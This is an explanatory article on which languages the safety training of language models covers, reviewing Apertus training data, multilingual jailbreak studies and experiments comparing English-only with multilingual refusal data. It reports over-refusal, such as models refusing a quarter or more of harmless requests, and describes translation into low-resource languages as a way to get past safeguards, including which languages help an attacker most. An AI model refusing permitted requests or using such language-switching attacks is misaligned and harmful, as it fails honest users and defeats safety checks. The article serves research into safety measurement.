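# Language coverage in the safety training of language models

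## What the choice is and why it arises

A large language model is a computer program that learns patterns from a very large body of text and uses them to write text, such as answers to questions. Developers also train these models to refuse some requests, such as a request for help with forging a prescription. They do most of this refusal training in English, but the models can also read and write many other languages that appear in the text they learn from. A request that a model refuses in English may therefore get a full answer in Bengali or Swahili. Developers have to decide which languages their examples of refusal should cover, whether that is every language the model has text for or a smaller set.

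The mismatch comes from the order in which developers train a model. According to Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2023) in *Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models*, a model picks up its languages in the first stage of training, and the later stage meant to make it safe does not handle them properly. A stage's language coverage is the set of languages present in that stage of training or testing, so the number of languages a model covers depends on the stage.

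### The stages, and the languages in each

The first stage is pretraining. The program reads text, mostly from the web, and repeatedly predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one). Training adjusts the program's internal numbers to make the right token more likely. Nobody writes example answers at this stage. The resulting program can continue almost any text but is a poor assistant, because it may well follow a question with more questions.

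Instruction tuning trains a pretrained language model to answer requests. The usual method is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which is further training on example requests paired with the desired answers.

Safety tuning is the stage after pretraining that uses safety data, meaning examples that teach a model to refuse harmful requests and to answer harmless ones that look similar. The harmless examples matter as much as the refusals, because a model trained only on refusals of questions about forged prescriptions may also refuse to help a pharmacist who wants to know how to spot one. Developers can do safety tuning by supervised fine-tuning (SFT), with a refusal as the desired answer to a harmful request. Many add direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of answers to the same request so that the model favours the preferred one. DPO doesn't need a reward model, which is a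 separate model trained to score answers. In practice, safety tuning is not always a separate stage, and developers often mix safety examples in with the general instruction data.

Apertus, a family of open models from the Swiss universities ETH Zurich and EPFL and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre, is a useful example because its developers publish what went into each training stage. Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Democratizing Open and Compliant LLMs for Global Language Environments*, reported pretraining the first version on 15 trillion tokens of text in 1,811 languages, about 40% of it in languages other than English. The other training stages covered far fewer languages.

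| Step in building and testing Apertus (2025) | Languages |
|---|---|
| Pretraining text | 1,811 |
| Removal of toxic documents from that text | 9 |
| Training after pretraining | 149 |
| Tests of knowledge and ability | about 94 |
| Multilingual safety test | 12 |

The second row means that the team discarded the 5% of documents that its classifiers rated most toxic in each of nine large languages, and had no such classifier for the other languages. On the last row, Hernández-Cano and colleagues concede that their safety testing does not cover all the languages they trained on.

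In October 2026, three ETH Zurich researchers, two of them senior members of the Apertus project, published safety data in 44 languages (Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag, 2026, *How I Aligned Your Model*). That is a lot for safety data, but it is still one language for every 41 in the pretraining text. Coverage can also shrink within a single model's later training. Apertus 1.5, the successor to Apertus, is an example (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026, *From Open Text Models to Open Multimodal Reasoners*). Its reinforcement learning stage, which rewards answers that a program can check, included reasoning tasks translated into 12 languages. The last alignment stage of the smaller model used 8,354 safety prompts, all from a dataset labelled as English.

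### What it means to have text in a language

The figure of 1,811 may be higher than the number of languages in the everyday sense. It comes from FineWeb2, a collection of web text that Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2025) assembled from almost 100 snapshots of the public web. There were too many documents to sort by language by hand, so the team used an automatic classifier with 1,880 labels. The classifier separates scripts as well as languages, so Standard Arabic in Arabic letters and Standard Arabic in Latin letters get different labels. Penedo and colleagues refer to "over 1000 languages", as do Xu and colleagues when they look back on the first Apertus.

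A model can know a language poorly even if its pretraining data includes some text in that language. The Apertus team kept languages in roughly their proportions on the web, where the amount of text drops quickly after the largest few. When Xu and colleagues asked bilingual raters to score translations from 0 to 100%, the smaller first-generation Apertus model averaged 97% from English into Croatian and 25% from English into the German dialect of St. Gallen. So a rule such as "safety data for every language in the pretraining text" would cover many languages in which the model can barely hold a conversation.

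Researchers call a language high-resource if there is much digital text for training and low-resource if there is little, but they draw the line in different places. Deng and colleagues used each language's share of Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages, and counted languages above 1% as high-resource, those from 0.1% to 1% as medium, and those below 0.1% as low. The Apertus team treated the 20 languages with the most web text as a group and applied its quality filter only to those. Two studies of "low-resource languages" may therefore have tested quite different languages.

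A low-resource language can also have many speakers. Bengali is low-resource under the Common Crawl rule, but Deng and colleagues put its native speakers at 285 million. *The Multilingual Divide and Its Impact on Global AI Safety* (Peppin, Kreutzer and colleagues, 2025) argues more generally that the amount of text in a language reflects who had computers, money and institutions, and is out of proportion to how many people speak it. It adds that people speak more than 7,000 languages, but easily available data covers only about 1,500.

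### How researchers score the result

To test whether safety tuning has worked in a language, researchers send the model both harmful and harmless requests. The attack success rate is the share of harmful requests that the model answers with harmful content. Over-refusal is measured as the share of harmless requests that the model refuses. It is easy to get a good score on either measure alone. For example, a model that refuses every request has an attack success rate of zero.

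Most test requests in languages other than English are translations. To localize a prompt, a person or program also rewrites it around people, groups or events from the place where the language is spoken. Neuwinger and colleagues give local extremist movements and slurs for particular communities as examples of what a translation from English leaves out. This matters for the choice of languages because a model trained to refuse harmful requests in English may also refuse to give a bomb recipe in another language, but still produce an insult that has no English equivalent.

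Reading thousands of answers in dozens of languages is slow, so researchers usually use a judge model, a language model that decides whether another model's answer is harmful or is a refusal. Peppin and colleagues warn that such judges are probably less reliable in low-resource languages, which are the languages in dispute. A guard model is a separate classifier that screens requests or answers for harmful content while people are using the system. It has its own training data and so its own language coverage.

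Cross-lingual transfer means that behaviour learned from examples in one language appears in another. To measure it, researchers use a held-out language, which they deliberately leave out of the safety data and use only for testing. If refusals improve in that language after safety tuning in others, transfer has occurred. Researchers cannot distinguish transfer from direct learning if they test only the languages in the safety data.

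### Four answers

One option is to make safety data in every language the model has text for, so that safety doesn't depend on transfer from other languages. But this data is hard to get. Neuwinger and colleagues note that native speakers are expensive and slow to recruit for such unpleasant work, and that language models often refuse to write or translate harmful requests. Machine translation is weakest in languages with little text, and Peppin and colleagues point out that a translated safety prompt can lose its harmful intent or become nonsense. A badly translated example may therefore be less useful than a good example in another language.

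A developer might instead pick a subset of languages that varies in language family, script and amount of available text, and rely on safe behaviour transferring to the others. How well this works depends on how far the behaviour transfers, especially to the languages with the least text. The developer can also try to strengthen this transfer. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues, 2026) reviews 50 studies and sorts the existing methods into three kinds: collecting better data in the target languages, changing the training objective so that safe behaviour spreads between languages, and editing the parts of the model that seem to carry that behaviour. The last two kinds can work with little or no safety data in the target language.

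Developers who use only English safety data are also betting that safety will transfer, in this case from a single language. This approach is cheap, and English has the best examples and the best judges. It is also close to the default, since instruction-tuning data is almost entirely in English, according to Peppin and colleagues. Lemofouet and colleagues conclude from the studies they reviewed that safety learned in English does not transfer reliably to other languages. That counts against relying on English alone, but it doesn't establish how many more languages would be needed.

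The remaining option is for the developer to name a short list of supported languages, do the safety work for those, and warn people about using the model in any other, as Meta does for its Llama models. The developer is then honest about what it has tested, but the list does not change what the model can do. Peppin and colleagues observe that the French company Mistral claims support for only a handful of languages, yet speakers of many others rely heavily on its models. They also note that many web datasets labelled as a single language include text in others, so most models are trained on many languages by default.

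### Two aims that call for different languages

Which choice looks best depends on what the safety data is for, and people often conflate two aims. Deng and colleagues distinguish between unintentional and intentional cases. In the unintentional case, someone asks a question in their own language and receives harmful content because the safeguards don't work in that language. In the intentional case, someone who wants harmful content uses another language to get around the safeguards. They may use a free translation service if needed, and combine the switch of language with other tricks.

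When the aim is to protect the first person, a language's priority depends on how many people use the model in it, rather than how many speak it, because a failure affects more people when there are more users. This aim also includes reducing over-refusal, because the model also fails a Bengali speaker when it refuses to answer a harmless medical question.

Stopping an attacker depends on the language with the weakest safety training among those the model understands, and hardly on how many people speak it. In a language the model hardly knows, it produces garbled or irrelevant answers, which Deng and colleagues counted separately as invalid. The most useful languages for an attacker are therefore probably those in which the model is fluent enough to help but has had little safety training.

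The two aims can differ widely, as an invented example shows. A model has users in three languages, and each user sends one request a month that the model should refuse. The developer can afford safety data for only one language, which would halve the attack success rate in that language and change nothing in the others.

| Language | Users | Attack success rate | Harmful answers a month | Harmful answers avoided by halving the rate | Attacker's chance after halving the rate |
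|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10,000,000 | 2% | 200,000 | 100,000 | 64% |
| B | 1,000,000 | 10% | 100,000 | 50,000 | 63% |
| C | 50,000 | 60% | 30,000 | 15,000 | 38% |

The last column is about an attacker who tries the same request in all three languages and needs only one attempt to work. If failures in the three languages are independent, the attacker's chance of success before any new safety data is 1 − (0.98 × 0.90 × 0.40), or about 65%. Safety data in C cuts this chance to 38%, while safety data in A barely changes it. The languages rank C, B, A by how much safety data in each reduces the attacker's chance, and A, B, C by how much harm it spares ordinary users.

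Failures in real models overlap more than this. Deng and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-4 on harmful requests that native speakers had translated into nine languages. On average, it gave unsafe answers to about 6% of the requests in each language, but 27% of the requests drew an unsafe answer in at least one language. If failures were independent, the second figure would have been at least 42%, so some requests must have drawn unsafe answers in several languages. Even with this overlap, the failure rate is 6% or 27% depending on which of the two people one has in mind.

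The aims also change how the four answers compare. A warning about unsupported languages helps an honest user be careful, but an attacker could use it to choose a language. Someone choosing a varied subset for the first aim would start with the languages that have the most users. For the second, they would choose the set that most helps the weakest languages, which might include none of the big ones. Safety data in every language would serve both aims if the data were good.

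How much weight the second aim deserves depends partly on how the developer releases the model. Apertus has open weights, so anyone can download it, and Hernández-Cano and colleagues accept that further training can undo their safeguards. They left resistance to deliberate attacks to guard models and similar protections run by whoever deploys the model. An attacker who can retrain Apertus doesn't need to look for its weakest language, so the case for wide coverage in such a model rests mainly on the benefit to ordinary users. When people can reach a model only through its developer's own service, attackers have no access to the weights, and using a poorly covered language may be one of the easier ways to get past its safeguards.

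## How safety differs by language in released models

Researchers can test a finished model in many languages without knowing how its developer trained it. *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4* (Yong, Menghini and Bach, 2023) found that GPT-4 gave harmful answers to fewer than 1% of harmful requests in English. When the same requests were translated into four low-resource languages, 79% of them got a harmful answer in at least one of the four.

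Leading chatbots now resist jailbreaking better, at least when a request is simply translated. Marx and Dunaiski (2026), in *Multilingual jailbreaking of LLMs using low-resource languages*, tested single requests in Afrikaans, Swahili, Xhosa and Zulu on ChatGPT, Claude, DeepSeek, Gemini and Grok, and found that translation alone was ineffective. But the Frontier Model Forum (2026), the industry body of the largest AI developers, warns in *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* that safety training can still degrade outside English, particularly in lower-resource languages and in requests that mix languages.

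### Ten models in 79 languages

Four languages are a small sample, and a much wider test from October 2026 gives a less reassuring picture. In *Global Security Blind Spots*, Migone (2026) sent harmful requests to ten widely used models in English and in translation into 78 low-resource languages. Among the requests that a model answered safely in English, the average share that drew an unsafe answer in translation ranged from 21.9% to 44.4% across the ten models.

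Welo Data (2026), which sells multilingual data and testing to AI developers, lists Migone as a vice president, so the company has a commercial interest in the result. It had already described what appears to be the same experiment in *The Hidden Flaw in LLM Safety* (2025). The experiment used requests from five public datasets, covering 14 categories of harm and translated with commercial software. People checked samples of the translations, and an automated grader rated more than 210,000 answers, about 270 for each model in each language.

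Migone starts from safe English answers because some models are unsafe in English too. Welo Data instead reported the simple difference between English and other languages. The share of unsafe answers was 20 to 25 percentage points higher outside English in the group of models with the largest gap, and less than 6 points higher in the group with the smallest gap. But the models with the smallest gap were not the safest. They gave many unsafe answers in every language, so the simple difference makes them look safer than they are.

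Migone's measure has its own drawback because it can't fall below zero. If a model gave an unsafe answer to one request in five, at random, in every language, it would have no language gap, but 20% of the requests it answered safely in English would still draw an unsafe answer in translation. The range of 21.9% to 44.4% is therefore good evidence that a safe answer in English is a poor guide to the answer in another language, but the difference in safety between English and other languages is probably smaller than these figures.

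Unsafe answers clustered in certain language families, which were broadly the same for all the models. Welo Data named two African families, Niger-Congo (which includes Swahili, Yoruba and Zulu) and Nilo-Saharan (which includes Luo), where the odds of an unsafe answer were 60% to 90% higher than in low-resource Indo-European languages. For example, a model that gave unsafe answers to 20% of requests in one of those Indo-European languages would give them to roughly 29% to 32% of requests in the African ones. Word order made no meaningful difference. The company thinks the pattern follows how much data exists for each family.

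The quality of machine translation probably follows the same pattern, which makes the family results hard to interpret. Migone acknowledges that the shared order of the families is confounded with broken translations. A garbled request could raise the unsafe rate if the model no longer treats it as harmful, or lower it if nothing harmful is left to answer. Translation can also distort the grading. *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026) found that harm ratings for 163 answers in Igbo, a Niger-Congo language of Nigeria, matched the ratings for their translations only 72% of the time.

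Bad translation is a weaker explanation for differences between models, because all ten received the same translated requests. Migone found that the pattern across language families varied significantly from model to model, and that this variation remained after every control. Some models therefore seem to handle particular groups of languages better than other models do.

Ranking the ten models by these rates gives unstable results. Migone tried three ways of conditioning on safe English answers, all meant to estimate the same quantity. Nine of the ten models changed rank depending on the method, even though the models' answers were the same.

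An invented example shows how this can happen. Out of 100 harmful requests in English, model X answers 90 safely and model Y only the 50 most blatant ones, which X also answers safely. When these requests are translated, X fails on 27 of its 90 (30%) and Y on 10 of its 50 (20%), so Y looks safer. But Y's rate covers only the most blatant requests, which are easier to answer safely. If only 5 of X's 27 failures are among those 50 requests, X's failure rate on them is 10%, and X looks safer.

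### Open models with gaps in both directions

Some models are safer in other languages than in English, which a measure that starts from safe English answers also can't detect. Neuwinger and colleagues reported English and translated results separately for eight models with downloadable weights, so a gap could appear in either direction. They used 200 requests from HarmBench, a public collection of harmful requests, in 60 languages, and 500 from a second collection, WildGuardMix, in 44 languages. The HarmBench requests are direct, while nearly all of those from WildGuardMix disguise their harmful aim.

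The table gives attack success rates, except in the last column, which gives the over-refusal rate on harmless requests that resemble the HarmBench ones. The number in most model names is the model's size in billions of parameters, which are the internal numbers that training adjusts.

| Model | HarmBench, English | HarmBench, translated | WildGuardMix, English | WildGuardMix, translated | Over-refusal |
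|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B (Alibaba) | 0.5% | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.3% | 3.5% |
| GPT-OSS-20B (OpenAI) | 0.0% | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0.5% | 31.8% |
| Gemma-4-31B (Google) | 6.5% | 4.2% | 0.8% | 3.2% | 3.2% |
| Olmo-3.1-32B (Allen Institute for AI) | 0.0% | 13.7% | 2.8% | 10.7% | 4.6% |
| Llama-3.3-70B (Meta) | 13.0% | 5.3% | 6.7% | 5.6% | 7.7% |
| Apertus-8B | 8.5% | 10.1% | 4.3% | 10.5% | 10.2% |
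| Apertus-70B | 8.5% | 13.0% | 3.2% | 14.2% | 5.3% |
| Apertus-1.5-8B | 0.0% | 1.9% | 0.7% | 2.8% | 25.1% |

Olmo fits the usual expectation that models are safer in English. It gave no harmful answers to the 200 HarmBench requests in English, but its rate in translation was 13.7%, so a developer who tested it only in English would have missed the problem. Llama's rate was higher in English, at 13.0%, than in translation, at 5.3%. Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, where 22 of 61 combinations of model and settings were less safe in English than in low-resource languages. Qwen's rate stayed at or below 0.5% on both collections, in English and in translation.

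The evidence for a gap is stronger for Olmo than for Llama. Olmo did much worse in translation on both collections, and in nearly every language. Llama's difference on WildGuardMix is only 6.7% against 5.6%, which could easily be chance. Gemma's rate was higher in English on HarmBench but higher in translation on WildGuardMix. Whether a model like Gemma is less safe outside English may therefore depend on the kind of request.

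The English and translated requests also differ in wording. The English figures come from the original requests. For the translated figures, Neuwinger and colleagues removed the words that made each request harmful, translated the rest, and filled the gaps with new harmful terms in the target language, making up to 15 versions of each request. Some of Llama's apparent improvement could come from the new terms. It could also come from weaker answers, since a muddled reply in a language the model writes badly doesn't count as harmful.

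The English sample is also small. A model that gives no harmful answers to 200 requests could still have a true rate of about 1.5%, so the small gaps for GPT-OSS and Apertus 1.5 on HarmBench may not be real. Olmo's gap of nearly 14 points is far too large to be sampling error.

Larger models don't seem to resist attacks better. On both collections, translated attacks succeeded more often against the 70-billion-parameter Apertus than against the 8-billion-parameter version. Neuwinger and colleagues used a judge model from the same family as GPT-OSS, so they advise some caution about GPT-OSS's scores. Their main results pointed in the same direction when judge models from another family scored a sample of 5,000 answers.

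GPT-OSS and Apertus 1.5 rarely gave harmful answers in any language, but they also refused 31.8% and 25.1% of the harmless requests (last column). These figures are probably too high, because safety experts who were native or fluent speakers agreed with only 65% of the "harmless" labels they checked. Even so, Qwen refused only 3.5% of the same requests, so a model can have a low attack success rate across 60 languages without refusing that many harmless requests. Qwen refused more of the harmless counterparts of the disguised requests (17.0%).

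### Failing to refuse, refusing too much and failing to understand

Outside English, a model can refuse fewer unsafe requests or more safe ones. *Scaling Multilingual Safety and Reasoning Evaluation through Reasoning-Guided Translation* (2026) compared two small open models in English and 11 other languages. Llama-3.1-8B refused 97.5% of unsafe requests in English, 80.6% in Bengali and 69.5% in Turkish. Qwen2.5-7B refused unsafe requests about equally often in every language, but it refused 6.4% of safe requests in English and between 13.0% and 23.7% in the other languages.

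Llama refused less often in Turkish than in Bengali, even though the web has much more Turkish text. This is also evidence against the idea that safety simply increases with the amount of text available in a language.

Other researchers tested the same Llama model and found different gaps. In *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026), the model gave no unsafe answers to 75 harmful requests in English, but it gave between five and eight in each of five other languages, or 9.3% across the five. The gap is in the same direction, but the test is too small to rank the five languages. The highest rate, 10.7% in Swahili and Bengali, and the lowest, 6.7% in Tagalog, differ by three answers.

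Attacks can also succeed less often in a low-resource language than in English. *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* (2026) tested six models in English, Yoruba and Nigerian Pidgin. The success rate of attacks on Llama-3.1-8B was 23 percentage points lower in Yoruba than in English, which the paper attributes to the model's poor understanding of Yoruba. The rate was 35 points lower in Yoruba for Aya 101, an older model built for 101 languages, which showed comprehension in only 28% of cases.

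This kind of safety has little value, because the model is also no use to honest Yoruba speakers and may become less safe as its Yoruba improves, unless its refusals improve at the same pace. Among the models that handled Yoruba better, GPT-4o mini went from 18% in English to 41% in Yoruba, while Gemini 2.0 Flash was safer than in English by 7 points in Yoruba and 1 point in Pidgin.

When a model searches the web, the language of the pages it reads can also affect whether it refuses a harmful request. *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* compared models' answers to harmful requests when the retrieved page was in English and when it was a translation. With translated pages, refusals fell from 21.6% to 14.1% among open models of 3 to 14 billion parameters, but not among those of 27 to 31 billion, where they went from 31.6% to 33.4%. Among models without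 public weights, refusals fell from 49.1% to 43.2%, but 9.0% of these models' answers about translated pages cited difficulty with the language, so the drop needn't mean more harmful answers.

In these tests, the size and direction of the safety gap between English and other languages depend on the model, and for a given model they can also depend on the language and the kind of request. The tests therefore give no single figure for how much safety a model loses outside English.

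### Why a gap cannot be traced to missing languages

Tests of finished models can't show whether Olmo needs safety data in more languages or whether Qwen already has enough, because the makeup of their safety data is mostly unknown. Qwen's developers might have used safety data in dozens of languages, or in only two with very good transfer to the rest, and the scores would look the same. Downloadable weights don't help much, since a company can release a model's weights and keep its training data private.

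A gap may have causes other than missing safety data. A model may have been trained on too little ordinary text in a language to recognise a harmful request in it. Yong and colleagues pointed out that nobody outside OpenAI knew how GPT-4 had learned its low-resource languages. If a commercial chatbot also uses a guard model to screen requests or answers, a test measures the whole service. The good results for the five chatbots in African languages could come from safety tuning, from guard models or from both.

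Apertus 1.5 is one of the few released models whose training data outsiders can inspect. Xu and colleagues reported that the safety prompts in the last alignment stage of its smaller model all came from a dataset labelled as English. Yet that model's attack success rate on translated HarmBench requests was 1.9%, compared with 10.1% for the first Apertus model of the same size. This might mean that safety learned in English transfers well to other languages. But the two versions differ in many other ways, and the newer one also refuses a quarter of the harmless requests, so it may just be more likely to refuse any request. To isolate the effect of language coverage, researchers would have to train copies of the same model that differ only in the languages of their safety data.

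## Training experiments: safety data in English alone or in several languages

Several teams have run experiments close to this design. Most of them compare safety data in English alone with a mix of languages.

### Two early experiments on different tasks

An early experiment had discouraging results even though its safety data included the low-resource languages in question. In *The Language Barrier*, Shen, Tan and colleagues (2024) started with the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 before any safety tuning and machine-translated English safety examples into nine other languages. The resulting data covered five high-resource languages (English, Chinese, Spanish, Portuguese and French) and five low-resource ones (Hausa, Igbo, Kamba, Khalkha Mongolian and Urdu).

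The harmful rate was the share of relevant answers that were harmful. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on all ten languages together lowered it from 77.4% to 57.4% in the high-resource languages, but only from 80.4% to 70.6% in the low-resource ones. Reinforcement learning with a reward model worked less well, with harmful rates of 66.0% in the high-resource languages and 78.0% in the low-resource ones. The reward model was probably part of the problem, because it picked the better of two answers in a low-resource language 49.4% of the time, no better than chance.

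The harmful rate leaves out nonsense and other irrelevant answers. Even after SFT, Llama 2 gave relevant answers to only 37.8% of requests in the high-resource languages and 28.2% in the low-resource ones. Multiplying the harmful rate by the share of relevant answers gives a rough attack success rate. SFT lowered this rate from about 26% to 22% in the high-resource languages but left it at about 20% in the low-resource ones.

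Failed transfer from English can't fully explain why safety training works less well in low-resource languages. When Shen and colleagues trained copies of a model on safety data in one language each, data in a high-resource language helped only the high-resource group, and data in a low-resource language helped neither group. They attribute the gap to pretraining, because the two groups had similar rates of harmful responses before safety tuning and a gap opened even with balanced safety data.

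Their test of this explanation is weak, though. They repeated the SFT on ALMA, a version of Llama 2 with extra pretraining in more languages. The harmful rate was 2.4 points lower in both the low-resource and the high-resource languages. Bad training data is another possible cause, since a fairly small translation model produced all the examples in languages such as Kamba.

Li, Yong and Bach (2024) found in *Preference Tuning For Toxicity Mitigation Generalizes Across Languages* that English data alone can work well on a different task. They trained models with direct preference optimization (DPO) on 24,576 English prompts, each with a toxic continuation and a non-toxic one for the model to prefer. They then gave the models opening lines in 17 languages that were likely to lead to toxic text, and sampled 25 short continuations of each.

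mGPT, a small multilingual model, wrote at least one toxic continuation for 46.8% of the openings before training and 3.9% afterwards. The figure for Llama 3 8B fell from 64.2% to 20.1%, and the other four models also improved a lot. In mGPT, toxicity fell least in Hindi, Korean, Arabic and Czech. The experiment included no languages with very little available text because the team's toxicity classifier didn't support any.

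It is easier to make a model safe at continuing text than at answering requests. Any non-toxic continuation counts as a success, even an irrelevant one, whereas refusing requires the model to identify what the person is asking for and withhold it. A harmful answer may also contain no toxic language, as with polite instructions for forging a prescription. A model could therefore stop producing toxic text in 17 languages and still give those instructions in all of them. Li and colleagues make this distinction and note that earlier studies had found limited transfer for refusals. Their result is compatible with the one from Llama 2 and is weak evidence that refusals learned in English carry over to other languages.

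### Four mixes of twelve European languages

*Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani, 2026) tests refusals much more directly. It introduces RefusEU, a dataset of harmful requests in 12 European languages. Language models wrote the requests directly in each language rather than translating them from English. Each training example contains a request, a refusal for the model to prefer, and a harmful answer for it to avoid.

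The high-resource languages in this study are English, German, French, Italian, Spanish and Portuguese. The low-resource ones are Polish, Czech, Slovak, Slovenian, Lithuanian and Latvian. These six low-resource languages all have far more digital text than those in the Llama 2 experiment, such as Hausa and Kamba.

The team started with 8-billion and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama that other people had modified to remove refusals. It trained four copies of each model with DPO, using a different mix of languages for each copy, and tested every copy on 1,400 new requests per language. The percentages in the table are averages over the six low-resource languages.

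| Languages in the safety data | Training examples | Attack success rate, 8B | Attack success rate, 70B | 8B answers in the language of the request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 0 | 58.99% | 68.69% | 84.4% |
| All 12 (balanced) | 34,668 | 5.98% | 0.77% | 70.3% |
| Six high-resource | 17,334 | 3.85% | 5.18% | 69.3% |
| English only | 2,889 | 3.29% | 9.06% | 47.3% |
| All except English | 31,779 | 2.89% | 2.86% | 69.9% |

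Krasnodębska and colleagues conclude that safety data in English alone is not enough for safety in other languages, and their results for the 70B model support this. In the low-resource languages, the English-only copy gave harmful answers about twelve times as often as the balanced copy, with the highest rates in Slovenian (19.80%) and Slovak (13.54%). It was even less safe in these languages than the version Meta released, which had a rate of 4.42%. The English-only copy was much safer in the high-resource languages, where it averaged 1.17%, compared with 0.17% for the balanced copy.

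With the 8B model, by contrast, English-only data gave a lower rate than the balanced mix, both in the low-resource languages and over all 12 languages (2.52% against 3.52%). The balanced mix had the highest average rate of the four 8B copies, although Krasnodębska and colleagues write that it had the lowest rates for both models. The English-only copy was also the safest of the four on RTP-LX, the collection of opening lines that Li and colleagues used. Neuwinger and colleagues describe the study as evidence that English-only refusal training "transfers unevenly", which fits the results better than saying it simply fails.

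### What else differed between the mixes

The 8B model's low rate with English-only data is less impressive than it looks, because that copy often answered in the wrong language. It used the language of the request in only 47.3% of its answers to requests in low-resource languages, and in only 23.4% for Slovak. Presumably it mostly switched to English, where its refusals may be strongest. The 70B copies almost always answered in the language of the request, so they could not benefit in the same way, which might be one reason English-only data worked worse for the larger model.

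Whether the switch to English is a problem depends on the aim. A refusal in English stops an attacker as well as one in Slovak. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, the safest of the released models the team tested, almost always refused in English. But someone who asked in Slovak may not understand the refusal, and a low rate of unsafe answers doesn't show that the model has learned to refuse in Slovak.

The mixes also differ in size, because each language contributes the same 2,889 examples. The balanced mix has twelve times as many examples as the English-only one, and the model went through every mix three times, so training on the balanced mix was also twelve times as long. A fairer test would keep the total fixed, for example by comparing 2,889 English examples with 2,889 spread over all 12 languages. Testing 34,668 English examples, the size of the balanced mix, would also help.

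The 70B results probably depend on which languages the safety data covers, not just on how much data there is. Going from English to the six high-resource languages multiplied the data by six, and the low-resource rate fell from 9.06% to 5.18%. Adding the six low-resource languages only doubled the data, yet the rate fell to 0.77%. In Slovenian, the rate fell from 19.80% to 11.14% and then to 1.47%, roughly as expected if examples in Slovenian or related languages made most of the difference.

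Small gaps between the mixes deserve little weight, because Krasnodębska and colleagues report only one result for each mix. Oddly, the 70B copy trained on everything except English gave harmful answers to 8.25% of Polish requests, compared with 0.55% for the balanced copy, although both had the same Polish examples. Either the English examples mattered a great deal for Polish, or results can shift by several points between training runs. The four 8B averages lie within about three points of each other, so their order could easily change if someone repeated the experiment. The 70B gap in Slovenian, about 18 points, is much less likely to be due to chance.

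The RefusEU training data includes no harmless requests, and the team did not measure over-refusal. Some of the low rates could therefore come from models that refuse more requests of every kind, including harmless ones.

The team also gave each copy simple everyday tasks, such as rephrasing a sentence or writing a polite request, and a judge model scored the results from 1 to 5 for correctness. In the low-resource languages, the 70B model scored 4.15 before training, 3.48 after English-only training and 3.31 after balanced training, the lowest of the four mixes. The 8B model scored 2.05 before training, 1.71 after balanced training and 1.14 after English-only training, which left it close to useless for such tasks in these languages. The balanced mix made the 70B model safest, but also slightly worse at everyday tasks than English-only training did. Scores on a multiple-choice test of general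 knowledge hardly changed, so the models had probably not lost much knowledge.

Two other features of the experiment limit how far the results apply. Meta had trained these models to refuse before the refusals were removed, so the new examples may partly have brought back old behaviour, which could be easier than teaching a model to refuse for the first time. The test requests also came from the same process as the training requests, so the rates probably make all four mixes look safer than they would be on unfamiliar requests.

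### One language at a time

Krasnodębska and colleagues also trained copies of the 8B model on one language each. Each copy was trained on 2,889 examples, so these runs avoid the problem of unequal dataset sizes. The table gives attack success rates, and its last column is an average of the team's results for each pair of languages.

| Training language | In that language | In that language after English-only training | Average in the other 11 languages |
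|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.9% | 0.9% | 2.7% |
| French | 1.1% | 4.3% | 3.7% |
| German | 1.2% | 1.7% | 6.2% |
| Polish | 3.4% | 2.0% | 8.6% |
| Czech | 1.2% | 2.4% | 8.9% |
| Spanish | 0.8% | 0.4% | 8.9% |
| Italian | 4.7% | 2.9% | 11.4% |
| Slovenian | 1.6% | 2.1% | 11.6% |
| Slovak | 5.0% | 3.6% | 11.7% |
| Portuguese | 4.9% | 0.4% | 12.1% |
| Lithuanian | 5.0% | 3.4% | 16.0% |
| Latvian | 8.1% | 6.2% | 22.0% |

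When the safety data was in a single language, English worked best for the other languages, followed by French, and the two Baltic languages worked worst. Even Latvian data was far better than none, since the starting model gave harmful answers to 59% of requests across the 12 languages.

For seven of the 11 other languages, including Latvian, Lithuanian, Slovak and Polish, English examples worked better than examples in the language itself. Some of these differences are only a point or two and could be due to chance. Still, the results don't support the idea that a language always needs its own safety data, at least for this model.

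English's advantage isn't always explained by the model answering in a different language from the request. The model answered Latvian requests in Latvian about as often after English training (53.2%) as after Latvian training (51.7%), and the results for Lithuanian and Polish were similar. English may have an advantage because the model had seen more of it than any other language in pretraining, and probably in its original refusal training too. The result for French is harder to trust because, although the French-trained copy gave harmful answers to only 1.4% of Slovenian requests, just 3.4% of its answers to them were in Slovenian.

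The quality of the examples also varied between languages. A researcher used machine translation to check 100 examples in each language and found that the answer the model was supposed to avoid was dangerous in 96% of the Polish examples but only 63% of the Latvian ones. That could have made the Latvian data less useful. But the figure for French was also 63%, and French data transferred well, so quality in this sense can't explain the whole ranking.

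Krasnodębska and colleagues also found that safety transferred better between related languages. A copy trained on Spanish had a rate of 1.9% in Portuguese, and one trained on Portuguese had a rate of 2.1% in Spanish. Training on Czech brought the rate in Polish to 3.9%, and training on Polish brought the rate in Czech to 5.6%. These rates are well below the average for most of the training languages.

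But data in a closely related language is not a reliable substitute. Lithuanian and Latvian belong to the same small family, yet Latvian data left Lithuanian at 18.0%, one of the worst results for any training language. Italian data left Spanish at 12.4%. English data did better than the related language in all of these pairs, so a developer who could use only one language for this 8B model would have had little reason to choose a related language over English.

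The team did not repeat the single-language runs on the 70B model, where English-only data transferred worst. A Slovenian or Czech run could have shown whether data in a related language would transfer better there.

### English with and without translations

Two further studies compare safety data in English alone with the same English examples plus translations into other languages. The main one is *Who Bridges Safety?* (Miao, Qiu and colleagues, 2026). *Who Transfers Safety?* (2026) made a similar comparison a few months earlier. Both trained less than 1% of a model's parameters, selected as important for refusing, so their results may not apply to ordinary fine-tuning, which usually changes many more parameters.

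The table gives average attack success rates on MultiJail, the collection of harmful requests that Deng and colleagues had native speakers translate. Its languages include Bengali and Korean, which are further from English than those in RefusEU.

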